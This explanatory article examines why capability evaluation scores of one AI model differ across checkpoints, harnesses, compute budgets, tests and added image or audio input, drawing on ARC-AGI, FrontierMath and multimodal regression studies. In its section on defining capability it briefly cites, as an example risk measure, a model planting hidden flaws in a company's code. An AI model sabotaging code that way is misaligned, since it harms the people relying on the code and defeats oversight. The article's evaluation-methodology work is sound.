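# How AI capability evaluations change when a model gains new input types or further training

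## What a capability evaluation measures and why two scores of one model can differ

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, such as prove theorems, write working programs or find security holes in software, rather than what it tends to do in ordinary use. Developers and outside testers use the results to compare models and to judge whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Each result describes one version of a model, tested in one way on one date. The same test may give a different score after developers train the model further, add images or speech as input, or run it with better tools and more computing time.

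OpenAI's model o3 is a well-documented case. The test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles using small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after an unstated transformation, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation behind the test, keeps 100 of the puzzles unpublished as a "semi-private" set so that a model cannot have memorised the answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) reported that a pre-release version, later known as o3-preview, scored 76% on this set with a small amount of computing and 88% with about 172 times as much. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released model scored 41% on the same set at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one.

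A customer who had read the December announcement would have expected too much of the April product. The opposite error matters more for safety. Someone who tested only the April product would not have guessed that OpenAI had run a system scoring 88% four months earlier.

ARC Prize lists five differences between the two versions. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview, the one tested in December. The released o3 accepted images, while o3-preview read only text. The released model also had less test-time compute, which is the computing a model spends on working out its answers. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. It did not train the released o3 on ARC-AGI directly, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are public. OpenAI had also tuned the released model for chat and other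 products, which brings its own strengths and weaknesses.

These five overlap. The first, a different model, covers three of the others, because new input types, new training data and tuning for chat each produce a different model. Only the limit on compute is unrelated to what is inside the model. The training on public puzzles was not cheating. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the foundation's later competition, describes the public training tasks as a way to expose test-takers to the basic knowledge the puzzles require.

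Top scores on ARC-AGI-1 are now too close to the maximum for the test to measure much. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed ten entries at 98.5%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% at both reasoning settings tested, although the higher setting still gained about two points on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The o3 case is of interest because of the reasons its scores changed.

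### How one model comes to have several versions

A language model is a very large network of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Developers set the weights in stages. The first large stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from general data to predict the next piece of text. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens the behavior that scored well. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A product name such as "o3" may cover several checkpoints, and customers often cannot tell which one they are using.

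A modality is a type of input or output, such as text, images or audio. Developers commonly enable a text model, called the backbone, to process images by attaching an encoder and an adapter. The encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers that represent what is in it, and the adapter, usually a much smaller network, converts those lists into a form the backbone can take in alongside words. Developers then train the combined model on pictures paired with text. This training can make answers to text-only questions better or worse if it changes the backbone's weights, but developers sometimes keep those weights fixed, which leaves the answers unchanged.

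Besides the model's weights, an evaluation needs a program that gives the model its tasks, carries out its actions, stores its notes and collects its answers. This program is called the harness, or scaffold. Elicitation is the wider effort to get the model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing time, the harness or extra training.

Harness choices can change a score more than a new model does. ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, puts models into small video games without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on it, and in July 2026 the company examined the logs to find out why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had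 to work out the game again at each turn, and once the conversation grew long, it could no longer see its early moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. With the same weights, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but ARC Prize later found a still larger effect with another OpenAI model.

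### A working definition of capability

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, proposes a practical definition in which a capability evaluation produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular use. The tester picks the measure (say, the number of hidden flaws a model plants in a company's code per month), builds a stand-in task that resembles it, gets the best performance they can on that task, and extrapolates to the real risk. The author admits to not knowing how to separate skills from tendencies precisely.

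A safety decision needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but a test run gives only the score that one set of prompts, tools and settings produced, and someone else may later get a higher one. A definition between these two is more useful for comparing scores over time: a model's capability on a test is the best score reachable with a stated amount of effort.

In symbols, let S(w, c, e, t) be the score that a model gets, where

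- w is the weights, that is, the checkpoint;
- c is the input channel, for example the same question as text or as a picture;
- e is the elicitation, meaning the prompts, harness, tools and computing time;
- t is the test, meaning the tasks together with the rules for marking them.

If B is the amount of effort allowed, the capability is the largest value of S(w, c, e, t) over all choices of e that require no more effort than B. A tester tries only a few of these choices, so the measured score is a lower bound on the capability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the best score reachable with a stated amount of further effort.

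The definition needs the words "a stated amount" because effort could otherwise include training the model on the test's own kind of task for as long as anyone likes. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes an untrained network of 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that the company's laboratory trained only on ARC puzzles. After a little over four hours on one graphics processor, including both training and answering, it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. It solved about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. If unlimited training counted as elicitation, an untrained network would have the "capability" to solve ARC-AGI-1. Whether further training reveals an ability or creates one is a separate dispute. Here, training that a tester does to find a model's limits counts as part of e and uses up part of B, while training that the developer does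 to make the next version changes w.

The definition gives two correct answers for o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. At the prices ARC Prize later applied, the 76% run cost $2,680 and the 88% run cost $456,000. So o3-preview's capability on the semi-private set was at least 76% for a budget of $10,000 and at least 88% for a budget of $500,000.

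Effort also needs a unit, because different units can rank the same runs differently. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported runs at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard harness, the maximum level scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000, while the low level scored 17.5% and cost about $38,000. The maximum level may have been cheaper because the model wasted fewer moves. With reasoning switched off, the score was 35.2%, about twice that of the low level. Because more effort by one measure does not guarantee a higher score, the definition takes the best result within the budget instead of the result when the whole budget is used.

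### Splitting a difference into steps

Suppose a tester has an earlier score with weights w₀, channel c₀, elicitation e₀ and test t₀, and a later score in which all four have changed. The difference between the two is then a sum of four steps, each of which changes one factor and leaves the rest alone:

```
S(w₁,c₁,e₁,t₁) − S(w₀,c₀,e₀,t₀)
   =  S(w₁,c₀,e₀,t₀) − S(w₀,c₀,e₀,t₀)     new weights
   +  S(w₁,c₁,e₀,t₀) − S(w₁,c₀,e₀,t₀)     new input channel
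   +  S(w₁,c₁,e₁,t₀) − S(w₁,c₁,e₀,t₀)     new elicitation
   +  S(w₁,c₁,e₁,t₁) − S(w₁,c₁,e₁,t₀)     new test
```

The sum works because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This holds for the true values of S, but measured scores also include sampling noise, since a model may get lucky with the choice of puzzles or answer the same puzzle correctly on one try and wrongly on the next.

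If a model has a 76% chance of solving any one puzzle, noise will typically move its score on 100 puzzles about √(0.76 × 0.24 / 100), or 4.3 percentage points, away from 76%. At 53%, the figure is 5.0 points. The noise in the difference between two such scores is about 6.6 points if the scores are independent, and probably less if both versions face the same puzzles, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Noise therefore does not explain the 23-point gap between o3-preview at its lower compute setting and the released o3 at medium.

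When a model gains a new modality, its score can change because its weights changed or because the questions are presented differently, and it helps to measure these two effects separately. If the old and new models answer the same text questions, any difference in score comes from the new weights, and a drop is called a text regression. If the new model answers the same questions as text and as pictures, the difference in score is the modality gap. Comparing the old model on text with the new model on pictures mixes the two effects.

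The size of each step in the split depends on the order in which the tester takes the steps. ARC Prize measured all the combinations needed to show this. It ran GPT-6 Astra in its standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, and in a "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Both settings belong to e, and the same arithmetic applies within e as between the four factors.

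| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 (semi-private) | Low reasoning effort | Maximum reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter harness | 98.0% | 98.6% |

The score rises by 81.1 points from the top left corner to the bottom right, but how much of that is attributed to reasoning effort depends on which change the tester makes first. Raising the effort first adds 45.2 points, and changing the harness then adds 35.9. Changing the harness first adds 80.5 points, and raising the effort then adds only 0.6, because the score is already close to 100%. Both calculations are correct. Either change can fix much of what is wrong with the starting setup, so the gain they share is credited to whichever comes first. Averaging over the two orders gives 22.9 points for effort and 58.2 for the harness, but these averages don't match any step a tester took, and calculating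 them requires all four scores.

Four factors can be changed in 24 possible orders, with 14 intermediate combinations between the two end points. Some of these combinations are impossible because a tester cannot give pictures to a text-only checkpoint, so the new channel can never come before the new weights. Others are possible but give odd results, because the value of a harness can depend almost entirely on the tasks. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a trial in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% in a game environment that the harness's makers had prepared for and 0% in an unfamiliar one.

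### Why the o3 difference has no split

We have scores for o3-preview and the released o3, but not the intermediate scores needed to separate the causes of the difference. Separating them would require, for instance, testing the released weights at o3-preview's level of compute, or o3-preview's weights at the released model's level. It would also require testing a version of o3-preview that had never trained on ARC puzzles, which ARC Prize said in its December report it had not yet done.

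Lower compute might account for most of the released o3's drop of 23 points or more from o3-preview, or for only a small part of it. The known scores, from two compute levels for each version, aren't enough to tell which. For o3-preview, going from 6 attempts per puzzle to 1,024, a 172-fold increase in compute, added 12 points. Taken alone, that gain suggests that cutting compute could hardly have caused the whole drop. But for the released o3, going from the low to the medium setting also added 12 points, and on ARC-AGI-2, where ARC Prize gives the prices, the medium setting cost only about twice as much per task. Extra compute may raise scores more at low levels than at high ones, or the two models may simply respond differently to it. Either way, a straight line through o3-preview's two December scores can't reliably predict what it would have scored with the compute a product would use.

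ARC Prize tried to run the released model at its "high" setting, which would have helped a little to answer the question, but the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before the runs failed or timed out. The medium run had the same problem to a lesser degree, with 93 puzzles answered. ARC Prize marks missing answers as wrong. Even if all seven missing answers had been right, the medium score would have been 60%, still 16 points below o3-preview's lower result.

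The effect of image input is equally unclear. o3-preview read only text, so it must have received the coloured grids as text. If the released model also received them as text, image input can only have affected the score through the weights, as a side effect of the training that added it. No published score separates that effect from those of the tuning for chat or the missing ARC puzzles. We can conclude from the four numbers only that OpenAI's changes, taken together, lowered the score by far more than chance would.

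### When the model, the effort or the test has changed

Two scores under one model name can differ because the model, the effort or the test changed. Evaluators need to know which in order to tell whether the earlier evaluation was at fault.

If the weights changed, the earlier result may still be correct for the earlier checkpoint, but people wrongly keep citing it for the later one. To establish that the weights caused the difference, a tester runs both checkpoints through the same harness with the same budget and tasks. This requires access to the old checkpoint, which for a withdrawn preview usually means asking the developer.

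When a score rises because testers put more effort into the test, the first score understated what the model could do. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% accurately reports its performance in the standard harness but is much too low as a measure of its capability. Every run in the Provider Adapter harness scored above 96% and cost less than any run in the standard one, so a budget large enough for the lower score would have covered the higher one. ARC Prize says it publishes both figures because they measure different things. The standard score compares models through one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter score shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

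Evaluators disagree about which kinds of effort should count. Responding to OpenAI's July experiment, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejected harnesses built to beat the benchmark but accepted general-purpose settings open to every customer "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). This rule suits a benchmark meant to measure how a model handles novelty, but it suits a safety evaluation less well, because a criminal can build a harness for one particular crime. Redwood Research therefore has the tester's own team stand in for the people who might misuse the model, with at least their skill and labour, and recommends repeating the evaluation as prompting and training methods improve.

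Two scores may differ without conflicting if the test has changed. The tasks can be different. In December 2024, o3-preview at its lower compute setting scored 82.8% on 400 public puzzles and 75.7% on the 100 semi-private ones, though with so few puzzles, noise could explain a good part of the gap. Tasks also change when publishers correct faulty questions. The marking can differ too. The failed "high" run of the released o3 would score about 30% if missing answers counted as wrong, but 82% if only the puzzles it answered counted. ARC Prize kept the run off its leaderboard because too few answers had come back, and warned that the 82% was probably too high because the easier puzzles had tended to come back first.

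A new input type, such as images, can involve a change to the model or only to the test. The model changes if developers have to retrain it before it can see images. If a tester shows pictures to a model that could already read them, the weights stay the same and only the form of the questions is new.

Press comparisons often use scores that differ in several of these ways at once. The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 was based on scores of 38.3% and 30.2%. OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself, in its own harness, on the public games, while the 30.2% was ARC Prize's verified score for Opus 5. The choice of games alone can change a score. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard.

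o3 itself was the subject of a second dispute, over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI had said in December 2024 that o3 solved more than 25% of them, at a time when most rivals managed about 2%, and in April 2025 Epoch measured about 10%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* recounts. Some commentators suspected deceit. But OpenAI's published December results had also contained a lower figure that matched Epoch's, and its research chief, Mark Chen, had tied the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Dataconomy (2025). In a statement that BusinessGhana reprinted, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computing time, or a different selection of problems: 180 in an edition from November 2024, where Epoch had used 290 in one from February 2025. ARC Prize added that the public o3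 was a different model from the one it had tested before release. So the weights, the effort and the test may all have changed between the two figures. Separating them would take runs such as the released o3, in OpenAI's December set-up, on the original 180 problems.

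## What adding images or audio does to a model's text abilities

The o3 scores don't isolate the effect of image input, because OpenAI changed so much else at the same time. Some developers have published more useful comparisons, in which a text model and a related model that also handles images or sound answer the same written questions. These comparisons show that adding images or audio can lower text scores, sometimes by a lot, but that the losses are avoidable. The losses also vary by subject; one model scored within half a point of its text-only counterpart in graduate-level science but eleven points lower in competition mathematics.

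### How developers attach a new modality

A language model represents each text token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. To process sound, it needs lists of the same length made from a recording. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA did this for Audex, a model that takes in and produces sound. An encoder cuts a recording into 30-second windows and turns each into 750 lists of 1,280 numbers. An adapter converts these into lists of 2,688 numbers, the length used by the language model, called the backbone, which then processes sound and words in the same layers. For output, NVIDIA added more than 70,000 sound tokens to the backbone's vocabulary of 131,072 text tokens. Audex generates speech the same way it generates text, by predicting the next token.

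Many image models have the same design, with pieces of a picture in place of windows of sound. *NVLM* (Dai, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an earlier NVIDIA report, compares it with a second design called cross-attention, in which the developer inserts new layers between the backbone's existing ones. These layers add information from the picture to the text tokens as they pass through, so the picture never joins the token sequence. Flamingo, an early model of this kind, turns the new layers off when there is no picture, which leaves the original text model.

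Training usually takes two steps. The adapter starts with random weights, so its output is meaningless at first, and training the backbone on that output would fit it to noise. Developers therefore begin by freezing the backbone (keeping its weights fixed) and training only the adapter. But an adapter is small, and in the first design a model with a frozen backbone does not get very good at pictures. In the second step, developers unfreeze the backbone and train it on questions and answers about images, which can reduce the model's text ability.

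### Why text ability can fall, and how developers protect it

The same weights now handle both text and the new input type. Training adjusts them to improve predictions on the current data, and nothing in the procedure preserves skills that the data does not exercise. Fine-tuning on text alone can cause forgetting for the same reason. Even small changes can do harm. When Kong and colleagues let the lists of numbers that represent text tokens change while training the new audio parts, text quality fell badly, even though the training data included text, so they froze those lists.

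The other problem is the training data. Captions and questions about pictures are mostly short and simple, and a model trained on them gets less training on proofs, programs and long documents.

One remedy is to keep the backbone frozen throughout training. Meta did this with Llama 3-V, a cross-attention model, and Dai and colleagues list no change in its average on four text tests covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. The model's text abilities can't change as long as the backbone's weights stay fixed and the new layers stay off for text. But the new layers added about 100 billion weights to Meta's 405-billion-weight model, and when Dai and colleagues froze the backbone of their own cross-attention model, it did moderately worse on images.

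A second remedy is to unfreeze the backbone but mix plenty of text into the training. Dai and colleagues did this with NVLM-D, which averaged 84.1 on the same four tests, 4.3 points above its text backbone, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. InternVL2-Llama3-76B, a model of similar size, averaged 69.9, 6.7 points below its own backbone. Dai and colleagues report that earlier open models also mixed in text but still got worse at text tasks, and they attribute the difference to the quality of the text.

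The rise of 4.3 points is weak evidence that pictures improve text ability. Three of the four tests were in mathematics or programming, and the added text included several collections of problems in those subjects, with answers that the team had refined using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues also credit the mathematics problems that came with diagrams. Training the same backbone on the same text without images would be necessary to separate the two effects. The result is also from 2024, and Kong and colleagues note that three of the four tests have since become too easy to distinguish models.

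The third remedy is to train on all modalities from the start, so there is no finished text model to damage. Researchers tested this in 2026 under much tighter controls than comparisons between released models allow.

### Paired scores for Qwen3-Omni and Audex

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues published scores on written questions for two pairs of models. The first pair is Alibaba's text model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and Qwen3-Omni, its counterpart for text, images and sound. ("30B-A3B" means that the model has about 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token.) The second pair, which is about the same size, is Nemotron-Cascade-2 and Audex, which was built on it.

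| Written test | Qwen3 | Qwen3-Omni | Audex's backbone | Audex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 85.0 | 73.7 | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| IMO AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 65.7 | 59.9 | 79.3 | 81.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 66.0 | 59.2 | 87.2 | 85.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.4 | 73.1 | 76.1 | 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects) | 80.9 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 78.9 |
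| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 62.2 | 52.4 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 51.8 | 11.0 | 39.1 | 39.3 |
| Finding a planted fact in 1 million tokens | 19.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 83.4 |

Qwen3-Omni lost at most half a point on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, but 11.3 points on AIME 2025 and 9.8 on IFBench, so a tester who ran only the first two benchmarks would miss the larger losses.

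One plausible reason is that a hard mathematics problem takes many steps, and a single mistake can ruin the answer. In a hypothetical example, a model that gets each step right 99.6% of the time solves about 85% of 40-step problems. If its accuracy per step drops to 99.2%, it solves about 73%. The same drop would lower its score on one-step questions by 0.4 percentage points. A small general loss could therefore be obvious on a test of reasoning but hard to notice on a test of knowledge.

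Audex did much better than Qwen3-Omni at keeping its backbone's abilities. Kong and colleagues describe the result as "marginal or no regression", which is fair for most of the tests. But Audex is lower than its backbone on 14 of the 18 text scores they report for both without tools. If a rise and a fall were equally likely on each test, 14 or more falls would happen about 1.5% of the time. The tests overlap in what they measure, so the real probability is higher, but a small general loss seems more likely than none. Twelve of the 14 falls are 2.4 points or less. The other two are 5.1 points on IFBench and 15.6 points on finding a planted fact in a million tokens.

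The clearest case of a hidden loss comes from an experiment in the Audex project. Kong and colleagues trained one version in stages, adding audio to a model already fine-tuned on text, and another in a single stage that mixed all the text and audio. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the staged version scored 86.3 and the single-stage version scored 86.8. But when they had to find a planted fact in 256,000 tokens of text, the staged version scored 99.3 and the single-stage version scored 6.0.

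Even AA-LCR, a test built for long documents, did not reveal the problem. The single-stage version scored 29.8 and the staged version 27.0. AA-LCR's documents average about 100,000 tokens per question, less than half the length at which the search failed. The models could also reason at length before answering on AA-LCR, but this reasoning was switched off for the search test. Either difference might explain why only the search test revealed the damage. Kong and colleagues suspect that long texts and long recordings are too different for a model to learn both at once, but they did not test this.

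### How far to trust the paired scores

Much of Qwen3-Omni's fall from 51.8 to 11.0 on AA-LCR, which looks like the worst regression in the table, is probably due to its shorter context length, the most text a model can take in at once. Kong and colleagues list a context length of 64,000 tokens for Qwen3-Omni and 256,000 for the text model. A typical set of AA-LCR documents exceeds Qwen3-Omni's limit. It also scored zero on a search through 256,000 tokens, four times that limit. Whatever the cause, a customer who switches from the text model to Qwen3-Omni loses the ability to work with such documents. But the score doesn't show whether training on images and sound damaged the model's reasoning over long texts. To find out, a tester would need documents that fit into both models.

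Audex and its backbone are both listed with a context length of a million tokens, so this objection does not apply to them. Audex's search score was still 99.4 at 256,000 tokens, against 100 for the backbone. The score dropped only at a million tokens, far beyond the 262,144 at which the team trained the model.

Kong and colleagues used developers' official scores where they existed and ran the remaining tests themselves. The AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond scores for both Qwen models are official, while the team measured both models on AA-LCR and IFBench. On LiveCodeBench, the text model's score is official but Qwen3-Omni's is the team's, so a difference in settings could explain part of that gap. NVIDIA had an interest in a competitor scoring poorly, but the 11-point loss on AIME 2025 comes from the developer's own figures.

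Evaluation settings can shift a model's score by as much as the gap between it and its backbone. On τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service, the official program discards the model's earlier reasoning after each turn. Kong and colleagues kept the reasoning from the latest turn, which added 3 to 5 points. Audex scores only 1.7 points below its backbone on that test. This comparison is valid because the team evaluated both models under the same settings, but it would mean little if the scores came from two different laboratories.

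A newer pair of Alibaba models has an even larger gap. On HMMT, another mathematics competition, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 89.0 and Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash scored 59.0. Kong and colleagues point out that Alibaba has not disclosed how the two models are related. If Omni-Flash isn't built on 35B-A3B, the 30-point gap doesn't show that a model lost ability by gaining new input types.

NVIDIA made Audex's finished text backbone by fine-tuning a model on text and then applying reinforcement learning. The Audex team started from the fine-tuned checkpoint instead, added audio training, and then ran its own, very similar course of reinforcement learning on text. The two finished models' scores therefore compare two complete training courses, one with audio and one without. They do not show what would happen if a developer added audio to a finished model and did no further training afterward.

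This matters because the later text training raised text scores a lot. IFBench rose from 52.4 at the end of the audio stages to 77.8 after reinforcement learning. ArenaHard, in which another model judges answers to open-ended requests, varied even more. It was 67.7 after the model learned to generate sound, 59.4 after it also learned to understand sound, 48.8 partway through reinforcement learning and 81.6 at the end. The finished backbone scored 83.5, so the gap was more than 30 points partway through reinforcement learning but only about two at the end.

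Measuring the effect of audio directly would mean comparing the fine-tuned checkpoint just before the audio stages with the one just after. The team's stage-by-stage results begin after the first full audio stage, so they leave out the earlier checkpoint.

### Training on everything from the start

Released models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of a new modality. Three studies in 2026 controlled for these differences by training small models from scratch, keeping the amount of text fixed and varying the other training data. They measured text ability partly with ordinary tests and partly by how well the models predicted the next token, which is a more sensitive measure at this scale.

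Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 250 billion tokens of text plus zero to 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text (*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*). The average over 16 text tests stayed about the same whatever the share of images. Spatial reasoning improved, even on questions asked entirely in words.

That result holds the text fixed and lets the total cost rise. A developer with a fixed budget faces a different choice, because every image token takes the place of a text token. Wu and colleagues estimated how much more computing a mixed model needs to predict text as well as a text-only model does. Let r be the number of multimodal tokens per text token, and let Γ be the computing the mixed model spends on text, as a fraction of what the text-only model needs for the same quality. The total cost relative to the text-only model is then

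```
(1 + r) × Γ

r = 0.1:   1.1 × 0.952 = 1.047
r = 0.2:   1.2 × 0.915 = 1.098
r = 0.3:   1.3 × 0.899 = 1.169
```

Since Γ is below 1, training on images partly substitutes for training on text. At the highest image share, the mixed model needs about 10% less text compute for the same text ability, but processing the images raises its total compute by 16.9%. Adding images therefore reduces text ability if total compute is fixed, but not if the developer adds extra compute for the images. These estimates come from curves fitted across models of several sizes, and Wu and colleagues warn that they do not guarantee the same recovery for a model of fixed size.

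Another complication is that the images in this study came with captions, which could account for the spatial gains. Much the same team addressed this in a second study, *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by training matched pairs of models at six sizes. Both models in a pair received the same text, including the captions, in the same order. One also received the images, while the other received blank filler of the same length in their place.

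The pictures made almost no difference to how well the models predicted ordinary text. The relative gap ranged from −0.095% to +0.128%, with an average of −0.006%, and the averages over 15 text tests were also close. But the largest model with real pictures did better on some spatial questions posed in words. The advantage was most consistent in locating objects, navigating and planning a sequence of moves, and less consistent in geometry and everyday physics. Since both models had read the same captions, the advantage must come from the pictures, unless it is due to chance variation between training runs.

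*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University, suggests that captions, rather than the images themselves, cause the text losses seen in other models. The study compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text alone with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other material. The model also trained on video without any words predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the text-only model, while the model also trained on captioned images did worst.

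Tong and colleagues then compared three sources of captions and found that those least like the web text did the most harm. Three sources is a small sample, and the team presents the explanation as a hypothesis, but it fits the padding experiment, in which both models read the captions and neither fell behind the other. Shared weights may also contribute to the harm. By default, Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate weights in part of each layer, and text prediction got worse when they made the two share those weights. Their finding that video does no harm therefore comes from a model partly protected by separate weights.

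All the mixed models did somewhat worse than the text-only model on a second collection of text, which was less similar to the training data. Their text skills may carry over slightly less well to unfamiliar writing.

These experiments provide little evidence about the tasks on which the released models did worst. The models in the first study by Wu and colleagues could take in only 4,000 tokens at a time, so the study could not test long documents. All three studies also measured text ability before any reinforcement learning, the stage that produces much of a modern model's skill at long mathematical arguments. The studies are good evidence that adding image input does not in itself damage a model's command of language, but they don't show whether the same training recipe would preserve skill at competition mathematics or the ability to search a million tokens.

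### Why pictures may help with spatial questions in words

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside multimodal models for the source of such spatial gains. They asked whether a model with visual training relies on anything visual when it reads only text.

Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers for every token, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues averaged the points for text and the points for images, and used the line between the two averages as the direction that separates text from images. They then erased this direction while the model answered text-only questions. If h is the list of numbers and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced h with h − (h·v)v, which removes only the part of h that lies along v.

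Erasing a particular direction in Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that handles text and images, lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a navigation task that describes a series of movements in words. Accuracy on simple logic puzzles rose by 5.6 points, which could well be chance with 250 questions per task. Erasing random directions did not have this effect in any of 101 attempts. In LLaMA-7B, the matching model without visual training, erasing the same direction lowered the navigation score by only 2 points. So in this family, visual training seems to have created something the model uses to follow movements described in words.

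Results were less consistent in other models. In the Qwen family, the text-only models already depended on such a direction, and visual training strengthened that dependence. Erasing the direction in the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL hardly affected navigation but hurt performance on questions about coloured objects. Overall, erasing the direction harmed spatial or visual tasks more than symbolic ones in nine of the ten models tested. The tenth, a larger Chameleon, showed this effect only after the researchers calculated the direction differently.

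This evidence suggests that visual training changes how a model handles text, and it makes the spatial gains reported in the pretraining studies more credible. Erasing a direction shows that a model depends on it, but not that the model is better than it would have been without visual training. The evidence also doesn't explain text regressions, such as why Qwen3-Omni fell behind in mathematics.

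### When training on text raises image scores

Further training on text alone can also improve a model's performance on questions presented as images. *Magistral* (2025), a report from the French company Mistral, describes training Mistral Medium 3, a model that already accepted images, with reinforcement learning on text-only mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. The team selected 38,000 mathematics problems from about 700,000, choosing ones that were neither too easy nor too hard. After the training, the model's score on MMMU-Pro-Vision, a set of college-level questions that the model has to read from images, rose by 12 points to 52.1.

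The likely explanation is that the backbone does the reasoning in both cases. Once the encoder and adapter have converted a picture into the backbone's own format, a model that has become better at working through a problem can apply the skill to what it sees. The same sharing of weights that lets image training damage text ability lets text training improve performance on images. (The modality gap is a separate measurement.)

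Text-only reinforcement learning barely changed most of Audex's audio abilities. Its error rate in transcribing clear speech went from 1.33% to 1.34%. For noisy speech, the rate rose from 2.73% to 3.32% during a step that trained the model to imitate stronger models' answers, then fell to 2.92% by the end. The sounds it generated from descriptions became slightly less realistic.

The type of data used in further training is a poor guide to which earlier results are out of date. An evaluator who tested Mistral's model on images before this training, and kept the result because the training involved only text, would have had a score 12 points too low.

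## How scores change when the same task arrives as an image or as speech

A new input type affects an evaluation in two ways. Testers can present tasks they used to set in writing, such as arithmetic problems, as images or speech, and the model may do better or worse than on the written versions. They can also add tasks that could not be set in writing, such as judging from a speaker's voice whether a remark was sarcastic. These new tasks have no earlier scores for comparison, because the text-only model could not attempt them.

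Most of the careful measurements concern speech. A question read aloud contains the same words as the written one, so if a model regularly answers the written version correctly and the spoken version incorrectly, the switch to speech caused the errors.

### Where 25 points went when text models learned to take speech

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, built eight speech models by training each of four text models in two ways. Two of the text models were from Meta's Llama family, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two were from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.5 and 7 billion. To each they added a small adapter and the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. Full fine-tuning changed all of a text model's weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) left the original weights alone and trained only 9 to 20 million added ones. The training data was about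 637,000 short exchanges with 1,604 hours of synthetic speech.

The test used 4,947 items from five parts of VoiceBench, a benchmark for voice assistants. The five parts cover elementary science, knowledge of many subjects, short factual questions, following exact instructions, and refusing harmful requests. Each model answered every item twice, once from a recording and once from text.

Xiang and colleagues report that the average score falls from 69.3 for the original text models to 60.5 when the adapted models answer written questions, and to 44.1 when they answer spoken ones. They describe the total decline as 25%, and attribute 8.79% to damage from fine-tuning and 16.46% to the modality gap. These figures are percentage points. The total loss is 36% of the starting score.

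The averages hide a large difference between the two training methods.

| Average over the four backbones | Original model | Adapted model, written questions | Adapted model, spoken questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 69.3 | 55.2 | 44.1 |
| LoRA | 69.3 | 65.9 | 44.0 |

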